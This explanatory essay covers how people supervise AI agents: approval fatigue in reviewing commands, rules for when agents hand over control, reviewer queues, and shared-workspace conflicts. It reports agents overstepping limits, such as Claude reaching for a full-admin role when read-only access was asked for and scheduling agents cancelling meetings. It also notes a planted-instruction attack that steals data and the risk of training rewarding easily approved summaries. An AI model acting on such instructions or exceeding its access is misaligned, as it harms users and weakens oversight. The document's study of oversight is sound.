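The testers weren't working on their own projects, and they might reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 82.2% of developers surveyed said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. People guarding their own company's database would therefore probably catch more than 13.6%. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

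Each tester saw only one altered prompt, so the results don't show whether a few people read every prompt or many people read some of them. The overall rate is fairly precise, because with 1,053 testers the margin of error is about two percentage points either way. The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain because it compares different people, and only testers with long sessions could see the dangerous command after 50 prompts. If people who clicked quickly got through more prompts, the group that saw the command late would have contained more careless reviewers from the start. Anthropic doesn't give the size of either group.

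The experiment also didn't report how often auto mode blocked safe commands, and a program that blocked everything would have scored 100% on detection. In real use, the software company Gusto found that about 10% of sessions included a blocked action. This suggests that auto mode doesn't block everything, but it doesn't show how many of the blocks were mistakes.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it was promoting a product and chose what to publish. Willison accepts that people tire of confirming actions and that auto mode is the better solution, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about hidden malicious instructions. In one example from his blog post, a software package contains instructions for the agent to download some files before running the package's tests. Each command would look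 like a normal part of the job, but the download program secretly steals data.

None of these objections comes close to explaining the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%. Even if developers working on their own projects caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still miss more than half of them.

### Low detection from the start

The fall from 17% to 5%, which looks like a vigilance decrement, accounts for very few of the missed commands. If the testers had kept up their early rate of 17%, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, and still missed 874. Most of the testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early, whereas the drivers in the simulator started at up to 88% and got worse.

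A prompt also stays on the screen until the user responds, while the clock hand's double jump is over in a moment. Reviewing prompts is more like a laboratory test called the Sustained Attention to Response Task, in which people press a key for almost every item and must hold back when a rare one appears. Their typical mistake is to press anyway. A user who approves a dangerous command may be making the same mistake because approving has become automatic.

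The testers may already have had that habit, since many people have spent years dismissing security warnings. Some may also have read the command without understanding what it would do, or understood it but assumed it was part of the study.

Anthropic could separate some of these explanations with a different experiment. If performance recovered after a half-hour break, that would suggest a vigilance decrement. Anthropic could also ask testers afterwards what the command would have done, to find out who had misunderstood it, and record how long each prompt stayed open, to help identify people who hadn't read it. Even fresh reviewers missed about five dangerous commands in six, which suggests that shorter sessions and more breaks would help only a little.

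### What experienced users do

An earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, examined how people's supervision changes with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users.

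Anthropic thinks users change strategy with experience. In its explanation, new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in if something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it counts against the idea that experienced users have stopped supervising. But the extra interruptions don't show that experienced users catch more errors. Only 32% of all interruptions were to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have been different from other users to begin with.

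Salerno and colleagues asked developers directly. Between June and August 2026 they interviewed 18 people who used coding agents, and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
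| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

One interviewee worried about permissions at first but kept seeing similar requests and said, "after that, I stopped caring". This sounds more like complacency than a vigilance decrement, since it developed over repeated use rather than within one sitting. Another found it exhausting to read and approve every request. A third said they had three hours to deliver something and did not read any of the generated code.

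Nearly half of the respondents said they read requests carefully, but fewer than one in seven testers refused the dangerous command. They were different people in different situations, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, people are often poor judges of their own attention, and Salerno and colleagues think the share who have become less careful is probably higher than reported.

Some systems learn from a user's past decisions which actions to allow in future. This is risky because repeated approval may not reflect a preference. If the user approved requests carelessly because they were tired or in a hurry, the system will learn to allow similar actions later.

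Asking people to set rules in advance doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and others wrote their own policies beforehand. The policies stopped fewer cases of the agent overstepping its task than either of the other methods. When participants could set a standing rule, they mostly chose "ask", which postponed the decision. They then explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the task.

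### Whether agents wear down their supervisors

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", so better-designed prompts alone would not solve the problem. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so the user starts to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. As the agent does more of the work, the user practises less and knows less about the current state of the project. The user then becomes less able to judge the agent's actions, and so more tempted to approve them.

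They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may train or evaluate agents using people's approvals. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training could favour agents that write them, making careful review even less likely. This could happen without any intention to deceive, because training would simply reward whatever people approve.

The paper argues for a position without testing it experimentally. The evidence for approval fatigue is good, but the claim that supervising agents damages people's skills depends largely on studies of other activities and on users' own accounts. For example, the paper cites initial evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. That is weak evidence about whether a programmer who supervises an agent for a year gets worse at spotting a dangerous command. A better test would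 have developers review code without an agent's help before and after such a year, and compare them with colleagues who had kept writing their own code.

Some object that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise partway through a longer plan. The February data suggest that users adapt by giving up step-by-step approval and interrupting instead, but it is unknown whether this makes them better supervisors.

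Anthropic addresses this by giving the repetitive checking to software, which doesn't get bored and can compare each action with the user's request. In one incident at the company, someone asked Claude to set up read-only billing access, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and auto mode detected the mismatch. Automating these checks would leave people more attention for plans, which they already seem to read more critically.

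Anthropic also has evidence from real sessions, though it is weaker than the experiment. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. If people follow that advice, manual sessions will include more of the work in which serious harm is possible.

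The two positions overlap more than they seem to. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend automating checks that don't need human judgement and reviewing related actions in batches. They also want organisations to schedule breaks, rotate supervisors, have people regularly do the work without AI, and avoid appointing reviewers who benefit from approval.

The main disagreement is over whether people will use the time they save to study the agent's plans or to start more agents and look at each one less. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), which leaves more work to review. People who no longer see individual commands may also gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge a plan.

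Plans also leave out much of what happens later. Suppose an agent proposes to copy a shop's customer records to a new database and delete the old one. The owner rejects the plan because they want to keep the old database for a month, which an automated check couldn't have accounted for. While carrying out the revised plan, the agent tries to delete the wrong database, and the check blocks the command. The owner could not have caught this mistake by reading the plan. But if the agent emails a discount code to the wrong group of customers, both the owner's review of the plan and the automated check may miss the mistake. To catch it, the owner has to look at the message and its recipients before it goes out.

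An automated check that filters out most safe commands could make the remaining prompts more worth reading. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and the check sends the user 89% of the dangerous commands and 2% of the safe ones. The user then sees about 21 prompts per 1,000 commands instead of 1,000, and about one in 23 is dangerous. Vigilance research suggests that people detect a larger share of signals when signals are more common. But 11% of the dangerous commands never reach the user, and some prompts will arrive after a long quiet period, when the user has forgotten what the agent was doing.

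Software could make dangerous-looking prompts more common by planting errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries. It would occasionally show a harmless imitation of a dangerous command and tell the user afterwards whether they caught it. Mackworth's work gives this some support, since feedback reduced the vigilance decrement there. In later experiments, people who had trained with frequent signals also did better when signals became rare. But employers could use the results to rank their staff, which Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge is a form of workplace surveillance. Users may also resent being tested by a tool that is supposed to save them time.

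For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves. Its experiment gives little reason to expect this to work if the reviewer has to answer another 50 prompts during a busy afternoon. A colleague who didn't start the task, understands the system, and has time set aside to read the whole change before it goes live would be more likely to find a mistake.

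## Deciding when control should pass

Reviewing an agent's work takes people's attention, so the agent needs a rule for when to ask for review. The rule limits only the agent's requests; the person can still take over at any time without the agent's consent.

### The cost of asking and the cost of continuing

Suppose an agent booking a hotel finds a cheap room that it can't cancel. It isn't sure the user's dates are final. It can book the room now or ask the user first.

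Let $q_A$ be the probability that the agent decides wrongly, $q_P$ the probability that the person does, and $L$ the loss from a wrong decision. Let $T$ be the average time until the person decides and $c$ the cost of each minute of waiting. The cost of switching, $s$, covers the interruption and the time both parties need to pick up the work. If the agent continues, the expected cost is $q_A L$. If the person decides, it is $q_P L + cT + s$. The agent should therefore ask when

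$$(q_A - q_P)\,L > cT + s.$$

Suppose a wrong booking costs £200, and the agent has a 20% chance of being wrong and the user 2%. Waiting costs £1 a minute because the cheap rooms are selling out, and the interruption costs the user the equivalent of £3. Booking immediately costs £40 on average. If the user takes ten minutes to answer, asking costs £4 + £10 + £3 = £17. Asking is better as long as the user answers in less than 33 minutes on average. But if the agent could cancel the room for £10, booking immediately would cost £2 on average, and asking would cost at least £3.20 even if the user answered at once.

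In the off-switch game, letting the person decide looked so attractive partly because waiting and interruptions cost nothing.

### Asking, waiting and then acting

An agent that has asked a person also needs to know what to do if no answer comes. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) studies this problem using the Electric Elves, a set of software agents that helped a research group at the University of Southern California. Each user had an agent called Friday, whose jobs included deciding whether the user would reach a meeting on time and postponing the meeting if not.

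In the first version, the Friday agent learned from examples when to ask its user, then waited indefinitely for the answer while everyone else sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute time-out, after which the agent decided by itself. One agent then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user hadn't replied in time. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation that Tambe didn't want to give. A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

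Scerri and colleagues concluded that an agent should plan a whole sequence of steps in advance, called a transfer-of-control strategy. For example, the strategy H(5)A gives the human five minutes to decide, then lets the agent decide. A strategy can also pass the decision to someone else or buy time, such as by postponing a meeting by 15 minutes.

To compare strategies, the researchers calculate the expected value of each. Let $Q_P$ and $Q_A$ be the expected value of a decision by the person and by the agent, and $W(t)$ the total cost of having waited until time $t$. Let $f(t)$ be the probability density of an answer at time $t$, and $F(\tau)$ the probability of an answer by the time-out $\tau$. If the quality of the decisions doesn't change with time, asking and then acting is worth

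$$\int_0^{\tau} f(t)\,[Q_P - W(t)]\,dt + [1 - F(\tau)]\,[Q_A - W(\tau)].$$

The integral covers the cases where the person answers in time, and the last term covers those where the agent has to decide.

Users took an average of five minutes to answer a message on their workstation, but an hour on a handheld device. If a user who hasn't yet replied is equally likely to do so in any given minute, 63% of workstation users would answer within five minutes, compared with 8% of handheld users. If the agent took over after five minutes without a reply, workstation users would therefore make most decisions themselves, while the agent would make most decisions for handheld users.

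The researchers' estimates show how much the best strategy depends on the situation (higher is better):

| Situation | Agent decides alone | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then agent decides | Ask, postpone, then agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
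| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The absurd values for waiting indefinitely come from the assumption that the harm from waiting grows exponentially. When the meeting is large and the user is hard to reach, the agent gains nothing by asking, because it would have to take the decision back almost immediately.

An agent should take a decision back once the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the benefit of the person's better judgement. If each minute of waiting does the same harm and a reply is equally likely in every minute, that point never comes. In the hotel example, an agent that was right to ask at noon would still be right to wait at one o'clock, because its expected remaining wait would be the same. A time-out makes sense if waiting becomes more harmful, as it does near a deadline, or if a long silence makes it more likely that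 the person is away.

Postponing helps most when the person is moderately likely to answer, because extra time makes no difference if they never answer or would answer quickly anyway.

In the final system, Friday used a Markov decision process, a planning method that works out the best action for every possible situation. Around ten people used the system between June and December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. According to Scerri and colleagues, the agents never repeated the earlier blunders, and their mistakes were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes too early. The users belonged to the researchers' own group and the study had no comparison group, so the evidence is encouraging but weak. Some users also started arriving a minute or two early so that Friday wouldn't decide they were late and postpone the meeting.

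The researchers also varied the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting. As it rose, Friday's plan had it ask the user in more situations at first, and then in fewer. Friday could decide alone when the penalty was low because its mistakes did little harm, and when the penalty was very high it couldn't risk a slow reply. In a separate test with randomly generated groups of decision-makers, the best strategy transferred control more than once in 70% of cases.

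If an agent's judgement is poor, its strategy can end with the agent entering a fallback state, such as letting a reservation lapse, instead of making the decision itself. The Friday agent that cancelled the research meeting would have done better to postpone it and ask again.

### Takeover as a cooperative game

Scerri and colleagues dealt with single decisions. Sandeep Banik and Naira Hovakimyan study when continuous control of a machine should change hands, in *Flip Co-op* (2025), *Flip-Team* (2026) and *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026). They model takeover as a game in which a person and an automated system each choose, at every time step, whether to request a change of control. Only one of them has control at a time. In the main version, both know the costs and try to minimise the same total cost.

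If the person has control, it passes to the automation only when both agree. If the automation has control, the person can override it, but an override without the automation's agreement takes effect only with probability $p$. Let $\Delta$ be the extra future cost of leaving the automation in control instead of the person. A takeover costs the person $h$, for example in attention, and a request to hand over costs the automation $a$. Measured from the future cost under the person's control, the options are:

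| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Automation keeps control | $\Delta$ |
| Person overrides alone | $(1-p)\Delta + h$ |
| Both agree to hand over | $h + a$ |

Overriding alone is better than leaving the automation in control when $\Delta > h/p$, so a less dependable override needs a larger benefit to justify it. Agreeing is better than overriding alone when $\Delta > a/(1-p)$, because the automation's request makes the transfer certain. Overriding alone is the best option for some values of $\Delta$ only if $p > h/(h+a)$.

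Suppose the person spends 3 minutes on a takeover and the agent spends 2 on a request, so that $h/(h+a)$ is 0.6. If $p$ is 0.8, the person should override alone when this would save between 3.75 and 10 minutes, and the two should agree on a handoff when it would save more. If $p$ is 0.3, the person should never override alone, and the two should agree on a handoff whenever it would save more than 5 minutes.

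The papers get the second case wrong because they compare an agreed handoff with an override but not with leaving the automation in control. As a result, their rule leads to a handoff for any saving above about 2.9 minutes. If the saving is 4 minutes, the handoff would lose 5 minutes to save 4.

They also define $p$ differently. In *Flip Co-op* it is human intent, in *Flip-Team* it is the probability that an attempted override succeeds, and in the third paper it is the person's propensity to override. The definitions have different implications for an agent's software. If a gate always gives the user control on request, every attempted override succeeds, and by the formula the agent never needs to ask. But a user who is reading email won't attempt an override. A request from the agent would help mainly by telling the user that something is wrong, and the model can't capture that benefit because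 both sides already know the costs.

The third paper suggests estimating the propensity from how often the person overrides the automation when it hasn't asked for help, and alerting the person if the estimate is low. However, someone supervising a faultless agent has no reason to override it, so this measure couldn't distinguish them from someone who had fallen asleep.

The researchers tested the approach only in simulations, in which a formula stood in for the human. *Flip Co-op* used a car following a road with a bend. In *Flip-Team*, which simulated lane keeping, the switching rule lowered the worst-case cost by 18.7% compared with constant automation, but by only about 1% compared with constant human control. The third paper simulated a drone descending to a target height:

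| Rule | Average cost | Changes of control |
|---|---|---|
| Banik and Hovakimyan's rule | 40.5 | 1.8 |
| Human always in control | 43.2 | 0 |
| Automation always in control | 45.6 | 0 |
| Human takes over when the error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 |

These costs are 6% lower than under constant human control and 11% lower than under constant automation. The paper's conclusion gives 35% and 47%, which its results don't support. The paper attributes the error-based rule's poor result to unnecessary switches, but that rule switched about half as often as the best one. The timing of the switches seems to have mattered more than their number.

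The simulated descent lasted three seconds and included almost two changes of control on average. In the driving experiments, one takeover took 2.72 seconds on average, so a real person would have barely taken control before the descent ended. The model includes a penalty for the effort of a takeover, but it lets the new controller act at the next step, a tenth of a second later.

### A reviewer who gets tired

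Asking has another cost if each request makes the person worse at judging the next one. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who catches a dangerous action with probability

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(r_{min},\ 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\ \ell - C)\bigr).$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of requests the reviewer has handled, $C$ is the number they can handle before they start to tire, and $r_{min}$ is their minimum reliability, which Turan sets at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20% at the 65th.

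Suppose an agent issues 100 commands, including 10 dangerous ones spread evenly among them. If the reviewer sees all 100, they miss about 4.4 of the dangerous ones, mostly towards the end. If a filter passes on only 30 commands, including 9 of the dangerous ones, the reviewer is still fresh and catches nearly all 9, so about 1.1 dangerous commands get through, counting the one the filter missed. But if the filter passed on only 5 of the dangerous commands, about 5 would get through, and it would be better to show the reviewer all 100.

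Turan ran a similar calculation on 125 coding-agent actions, deliberately choosing many that were hard to judge. A program gave each action a risk score and passed those above a threshold to the simulated reviewer. Turan then looked for the threshold that let the fewest dangerous actions through:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to ask about | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when asking about everything |
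|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At all three capacities, asking the reviewer about everything let more danger through than asking selectively. This result follows from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than measured. If the reviewer's reliability never fell, asking about everything would always catch the most danger. Turan acknowledges this and proposes a study of real reviewers.

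The assumed curve is also unrealistic in some ways. The simulated reviewer never recovers, whereas a real one could take a break after 25 actions and come back. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early. The evidence that people get worse over a session supports the curve's direction, but not its steepness or the best shares in the table.

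Even "dangerous" is partly a matter of opinion, since Turan was the only person who labelled the actions. When a language model labelled the same 125 actions in the role of three kinds of reviewer, it called 45 safe as the cautious reviewer and 87 safe as the pragmatic one. Two companies with the same agent and equally tired staff could therefore reasonably choose different thresholds.

### When requests have to queue

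The delay $T$ in the cost comparison also depends on how many other agents are asking. Suppose one supervisor takes an average of one minute per request, and each agent asks four times an hour. The standard single-server model in queueing theory assumes that requests arrive at random and independently, that the time to answer each one varies randomly around its average, and that the supervisor takes them in order without breaks. If $\lambda$ is the average number of requests per minute and $\mu$ the number the supervisor can answer per minute, the average wait before the supervisor starts on a request is

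$$\frac{\lambda}{\mu(\mu - \lambda)}.$$

With 10 agents, 40 requests arrive per hour, so $\lambda$ is 2/3, $\mu$ is 1, and the average wait is 2 minutes.

| Agents | Share of the supervisor's time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 30 seconds |
| 10 | 67% | 2 minutes |
| 12 | 80% | 4 minutes |
| 14 | 93% | 14 minutes |
| 15 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from 10 agents to 14 increases requests by 40% but makes the wait seven times as long. A supervisor with a lot of spare time can clear a cluster of requests before the next cluster arrives, but one who is busy 93% of the time can't, so each cluster delays the requests that follow.

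In the hotel example, asking was worthwhile if the answer took less than 33 minutes. An agent that applies this rule ignores the delay its request causes for everyone else in the queue. If all 14 agents asked half as often, the average wait would fall from 14 minutes to under one minute. Adding a second supervisor to the same queue instead would cut the wait to about 17 seconds.

The standard model assumes that agents keep sending new requests while earlier ones are waiting. If each agent instead stops until it gets an answer, the queue limits itself. With 14 agents that each work for an average of 15 minutes between requests, the average wait is about 2 minutes. The wait reaches 14 minutes with about 30 agents, which would spend half their time waiting or being reviewed. A manager who watched only the supervisor's queue might think that 30 agents was manageable, even though they would get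 little more done than 15.

### Waymo's backlog in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some answers came late, which added to the congestion.

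KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the requests came from more than 1,500 robotaxis and that cars were stuck for two minutes or more. One city emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's first-responder hotline.

The remote workers answer questions from the cars but don't drive them. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control*, the car can reject their advice, and messages typically take a quarter of a second or less to travel each way. The delays therefore probably came from waiting for a person, not from the network.

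The case confirms that a backlog can form, but it can't be used to test the formula. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 remote workers on duty at a time for some 3,000 cars, and that none of the seven companies a senator questioned disclosed how often such workers intervene. If each request took a minute, 70 workers could answer 4,200 an hour, or 1.4 per car. If half the cars asked for help every ten minutes during a power cut, they would send 9,000 requests an hour.

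The power cut also broke the model's assumption that requests are independent, because many cars had the same problem at once. This could happen to software agents too. If a popular website redesigns its login page, every agent that uses it may ask for help within the same hour, and a team that can handle an ordinary day will be overwhelmed.

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and says it is now adapting them to its current scale. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (ABC7 News, 2026) reports that Waymo can now send instructions to the whole fleet during a regional power cut, so cars don't need to ask at each dark traffic light. A supervisor of software agents could similarly answer one question about the new login page and apply the answer to every waiting agent, but a wrong answer would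 also reach all of them.

### Overconfident agents and absent people

Cost rules work only if the agent estimates its own chance of error well. Suppose the agent booking the hotel estimates a 5% chance of being wrong when the real chance is 20%. It calculates an expected cost of £10 for booking immediately and £17 for asking, so it books. The true expected cost of booking is £40. The *ProSoftArena* agents made few requests for help, which suggests this problem may be common.

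An agent also needs to tell which of its decisions are more likely to be wrong. Mirsky and colleagues distinguish between an agent's stated confidence and its ability to tell its correct judgements from its mistakes. If an agent gives every decision an 80% chance of being right, and is right 80% of the time, its confidence is accurate on average. But it can't tell which decisions to ask about, so when the stakes are equal it will ask about all of them or none.

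The software can instead estimate the chance of error from how similar past actions turned out, though this won't help with unfamiliar ones. Users can also set limits that don't depend on the agent's confidence. Scerri and colleagues let users forbid certain actions, and some used this to stop the Friday agent from moving meetings to lunchtime. Someone using a hotel-booking agent could require approval for every booking that can't be cancelled.

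Absent people cause a different problem. Banik and Hovakimyan's model doesn't include people who are asleep or on a plane, Turan's reviewer is always available, and the supervisor in the queue never leaves. Scerri and colleagues allow for slow replies, but a user who has gone to bed can't reply until they wake up.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the user is at their desk, where they take five minutes on average to reply, and a 30% chance that they have gone out for the evening. After ten minutes without a reply, the chance that they are out rises to 76%, and after twenty minutes it is 96%. An agent that still expects an answer within five minutes will keep waiting while the rooms sell out. One that updates its estimate will stop waiting, but it still faces a decision it considered too risky to make without help. It could reserve a more expensive room that it can cancel later or, if the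 user has named someone else who is allowed to decide, ask that person.

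## Alternatives to exclusive control

A person and an agent have to wait for each other only if they can't both use something at once. Designers can avoid much of this waiting by giving each a separate workspace, by letting both act and checking for conflicts afterwards, or by combining their inputs into a single action.

### A separate cursor or desktop for the agent

In April 2026, OpenAI enabled Codex to use a Mac in the background. According to OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026), Codex clicks and types with its own cursor, and several agents can run at once without interfering with the user's work in other applications. MacStories' hands-on account, *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature*, adds that applications don't come to the front when an agent uses them.

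An agent can work behind the user's windows through the accessibility interface, which operating systems provide for screen readers and similar software. *OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that this interface lists the elements of a window with their names, roles and values. The agent can press the element named "Save" without locating it on the screen, raising its window or moving the user's pointer. If an application doesn't label its controls, the agent has to use screenshots and coordinates instead.

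Codex could use Windows 11 computers from 29 May 2026, but not in the background, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Computer Use to Codex App on Windows*. It works on the active desktop and moves the user's own pointer, according to The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex’s Computer Use* (2026). *Three Ways Codex Can Use a Computer* (2026), a June post by OpenAI's Jason Liu on jxnl.co, also describes this limit and contrasts it with the Mac, where Codex can run in the background. A Mac user can therefore keep working while Codex runs, whereas a Windows user has to take turns with it. *Codex Computer Use on Windows* (2026) suggests leaving the computer alone until the task finishes, or running Codex in a virtual machine, a simulated second computer with its own desktop.

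Windows doesn't require a user and an agent to take turns. UFO2, a research system that Microsoft released in 2025, uses Windows' remote-desktop feature to connect the computer to itself, which gives the agent a second desktop in a small window on the user's screen. The agent's clicks and keystrokes go to the second desktop while the user keeps working in the first.

### Why an agent can't expect to have the computer to itself

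An agent in a benchmark usually has a computer to itself. Zhou and colleagues argue that this leaves out some of the difficulty of working on a real one, where the agent shares the machine with its user, has to act on windows in the background, and may find that the user's request has changed. An agent that assumes it has exclusive control, because it did in testing, will be wrong as soon as its user moves a file.

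Zhou and colleagues also let the model write short programs that carry out many operations, and decide when to take another screenshot. Across eight models on a benchmark called OSWorld-v2, this raised the average score by 19.6 points and cut steps per task by 53%, compared with an agent that only used the mouse and keyboard. This could make sharing a computer harder, because a program that performs 20 operations between screenshots gives the user more time to change something without the model seeing it. But the program can also check for changes as it runs. For example, it can confirm that each file is still there before renaming it, without waiting for the model.

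The team has released software for running agents on people's own computers and tried it on four tasks on a Mac. Qwen3.8-Max used 19.4 times as many reasoning tokens (the units of text a model produces while thinking) as GPT-6 Astra and completed fewer tasks. The team attributes the gap partly to Qwen's difficulty adapting to real conditions. Four tasks are too few to rank the models, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a user working at the same time.

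### What separate workspaces still share

Giving an agent its own cursor doesn't prevent conflicts if the agent and its user share an account. Suppose an agent is ordering printer paper in one browser while its user buys a birthday present from the same shop in another. If both are signed in to the same account, they share a shopping basket, and whoever checks out first may buy both items. The shop also can't tell the agent from the user. OpenAI warns that websites may treat what Codex does while signed in as coming from the user's account.

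The user can choose how much browser state to share with the agent. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* distinguishes a built-in browser, which has its own browsing state, from a Chrome extension, which uses the user's open tabs and existing logins. Liu writes that the extension stays in its own group of tabs, so the user can keep using Chrome. Separate tabs keep the agent from navigating away from a page the user is reading, but they don't prevent the mix-up in the basket. Giving the agent its own account, with a separate basket and spending limit, would prevent that mix-up.

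The clipboard is easy to overlook because it has no window. OpenAI mentions it among the things Codex can interact with. If the user copies a client's address and the agent then copies a password before the user pastes, the user could send the password to the client. An agent can avoid this conflict by entering text directly into a field instead of pasting it.

Files are shared too, unless the agent has its own copies. Programmers often arrange this with Git, which can create several working folders ("worktrees") for one project. OpenAI's *Codex app features* describes three settings. In Local, Codex edits the user's project folder. In Worktree, it edits a separate folder on the same computer, and in Cloud it works on another machine. Recurring tasks get their own worktree if the project uses Git, but otherwise run directly in the project folder, so someone who keeps a novel in an ordinary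 folder doesn't get this protection.

A worktree separates files but not everything a program uses. Two copies of a web application may still try to use the same network port or write to the same test database, and agents in ClashBench often took such resources from tasks already using them. Conflicts between edits to the two copies also have to be resolved when someone merges them, though that is usually a better time to do it than while someone is still writing.

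### Checking the version before writing

When a person and an agent work on the same copy, the software can let both proceed and refuse any change based on outdated information. H. T. Kung and John Robinson called this approach optimistic in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* (1981) because it assumes most work won't conflict.

The simplest form is a version number. Suppose a customer record is at version 7 when an agent reads it. The agent sends its change with the condition "only if this is still version 7". If the user has saved something in the meantime, the record is at version 8, so the database rejects the change and the agent has to read the record again. The database has to perform the check and the write as one operation, or another change could be saved between them.

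A version check catches a mistake that a fencing token misses. In the delivery-form example, the agent could get a new token and resend an old copy of the form. A version check would reject that copy, even without a lock.

Without a lock, though, only the first to save succeeds. If the agent saves first, the software rejects the user's change, even if they spent ten minutes typing it. The software should keep what the user wrote and help them apply it to the new version.

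Slow workers also lose repeatedly. Suppose a user saves a document at random times, $r$ times per minute on average, and an agent takes $t$ minutes between reading the document and saving its own change. The agent's attempt succeeds with probability

$$e^{-rt},$$

so it needs $e^{rt}$ attempts on average. If the user saves every two minutes and the agent takes 30 seconds, 78% of attempts succeed. If the agent takes five minutes, only 8% do, and it needs about 12 attempts, or an hour for five minutes of work. This is starvation again, caused this time by the absence of a lock.

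Giving smaller pieces of a document their own version numbers makes conflicts less likely. If a document has 20 separately versioned paragraphs and each user save changes one at random, an agent that spends five minutes on one paragraph succeeds 88% of the time.

### How editors merge changes

Refusing a change is wasteful if it could be combined with another. Git compares both versions with their last common version. If only one side has changed a passage, Git keeps that change. If both have changed the same passage differently, it marks a conflict for someone to resolve.

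Editors such as Google Docs merge changes continuously, often one keystroke at a time. Suppose a document contains the word "cat". The user adds "s" after the third character, and at the same moment the agent inserts "the " at the beginning. If the software applied the agent's change first and then put the "s" after the third character, the result would be "thes cat". Operational transformation shifts the user's insertion point by the four characters the agent added, so the "s" goes after the seventh character and the document becomes "the cats".

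Another family of methods, conflict-free replicated data types, gives every character a permanent identity. The user's change then means "put an s after this particular t", wherever that t has moved. This suits people who work offline, because their devices can exchange changes later in any order and still end up with the same text.

Both methods ensure that everyone ends up with the same document, but not that the document makes sense.

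### A clean merge that makes no sense

Suppose a user and an agent are planning a company dinner in a shared document. The user has just learned that 20 more people are coming. The agent has instructions to save money and has found a cheaper room.

| Line | Original | User's version | Agent's version | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guests | 40 | **60** | 40 | **60** |
| Room | Garden Room, holds 80 | Garden Room, holds 80 | **Library, holds 50** | **Library, holds 50** |

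The user's plan and the agent's plan each work separately, since 60 people fit in the Garden Room and 40 fit in the Library. The merged plan puts 60 people in the Library, which holds 50. The software reports no conflict because the changes are on different lines.

Database programmers call a similar problem write skew. Two parties read the same two facts, and each changes a different one, assuming the other will stay the same. A version number for the whole document would have caught the conflict, because the agent's copy was out of date. Separate version numbers for each line spare the agent from repeating its work, but they would have missed this conflict.

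Kung and Robinson's method checks whether anything a transaction read has changed, as well as anything it wrote. The agent's software could do the same by recording that the choice of room depended on the number of guests. When that number changes, the software refuses the booking and the agent looks again. But a language model may have read the whole document, and the software can't easily tell which facts mattered to the decision. If it treats everything the model read as relevant, even a corrected spelling mistake will block the booking.

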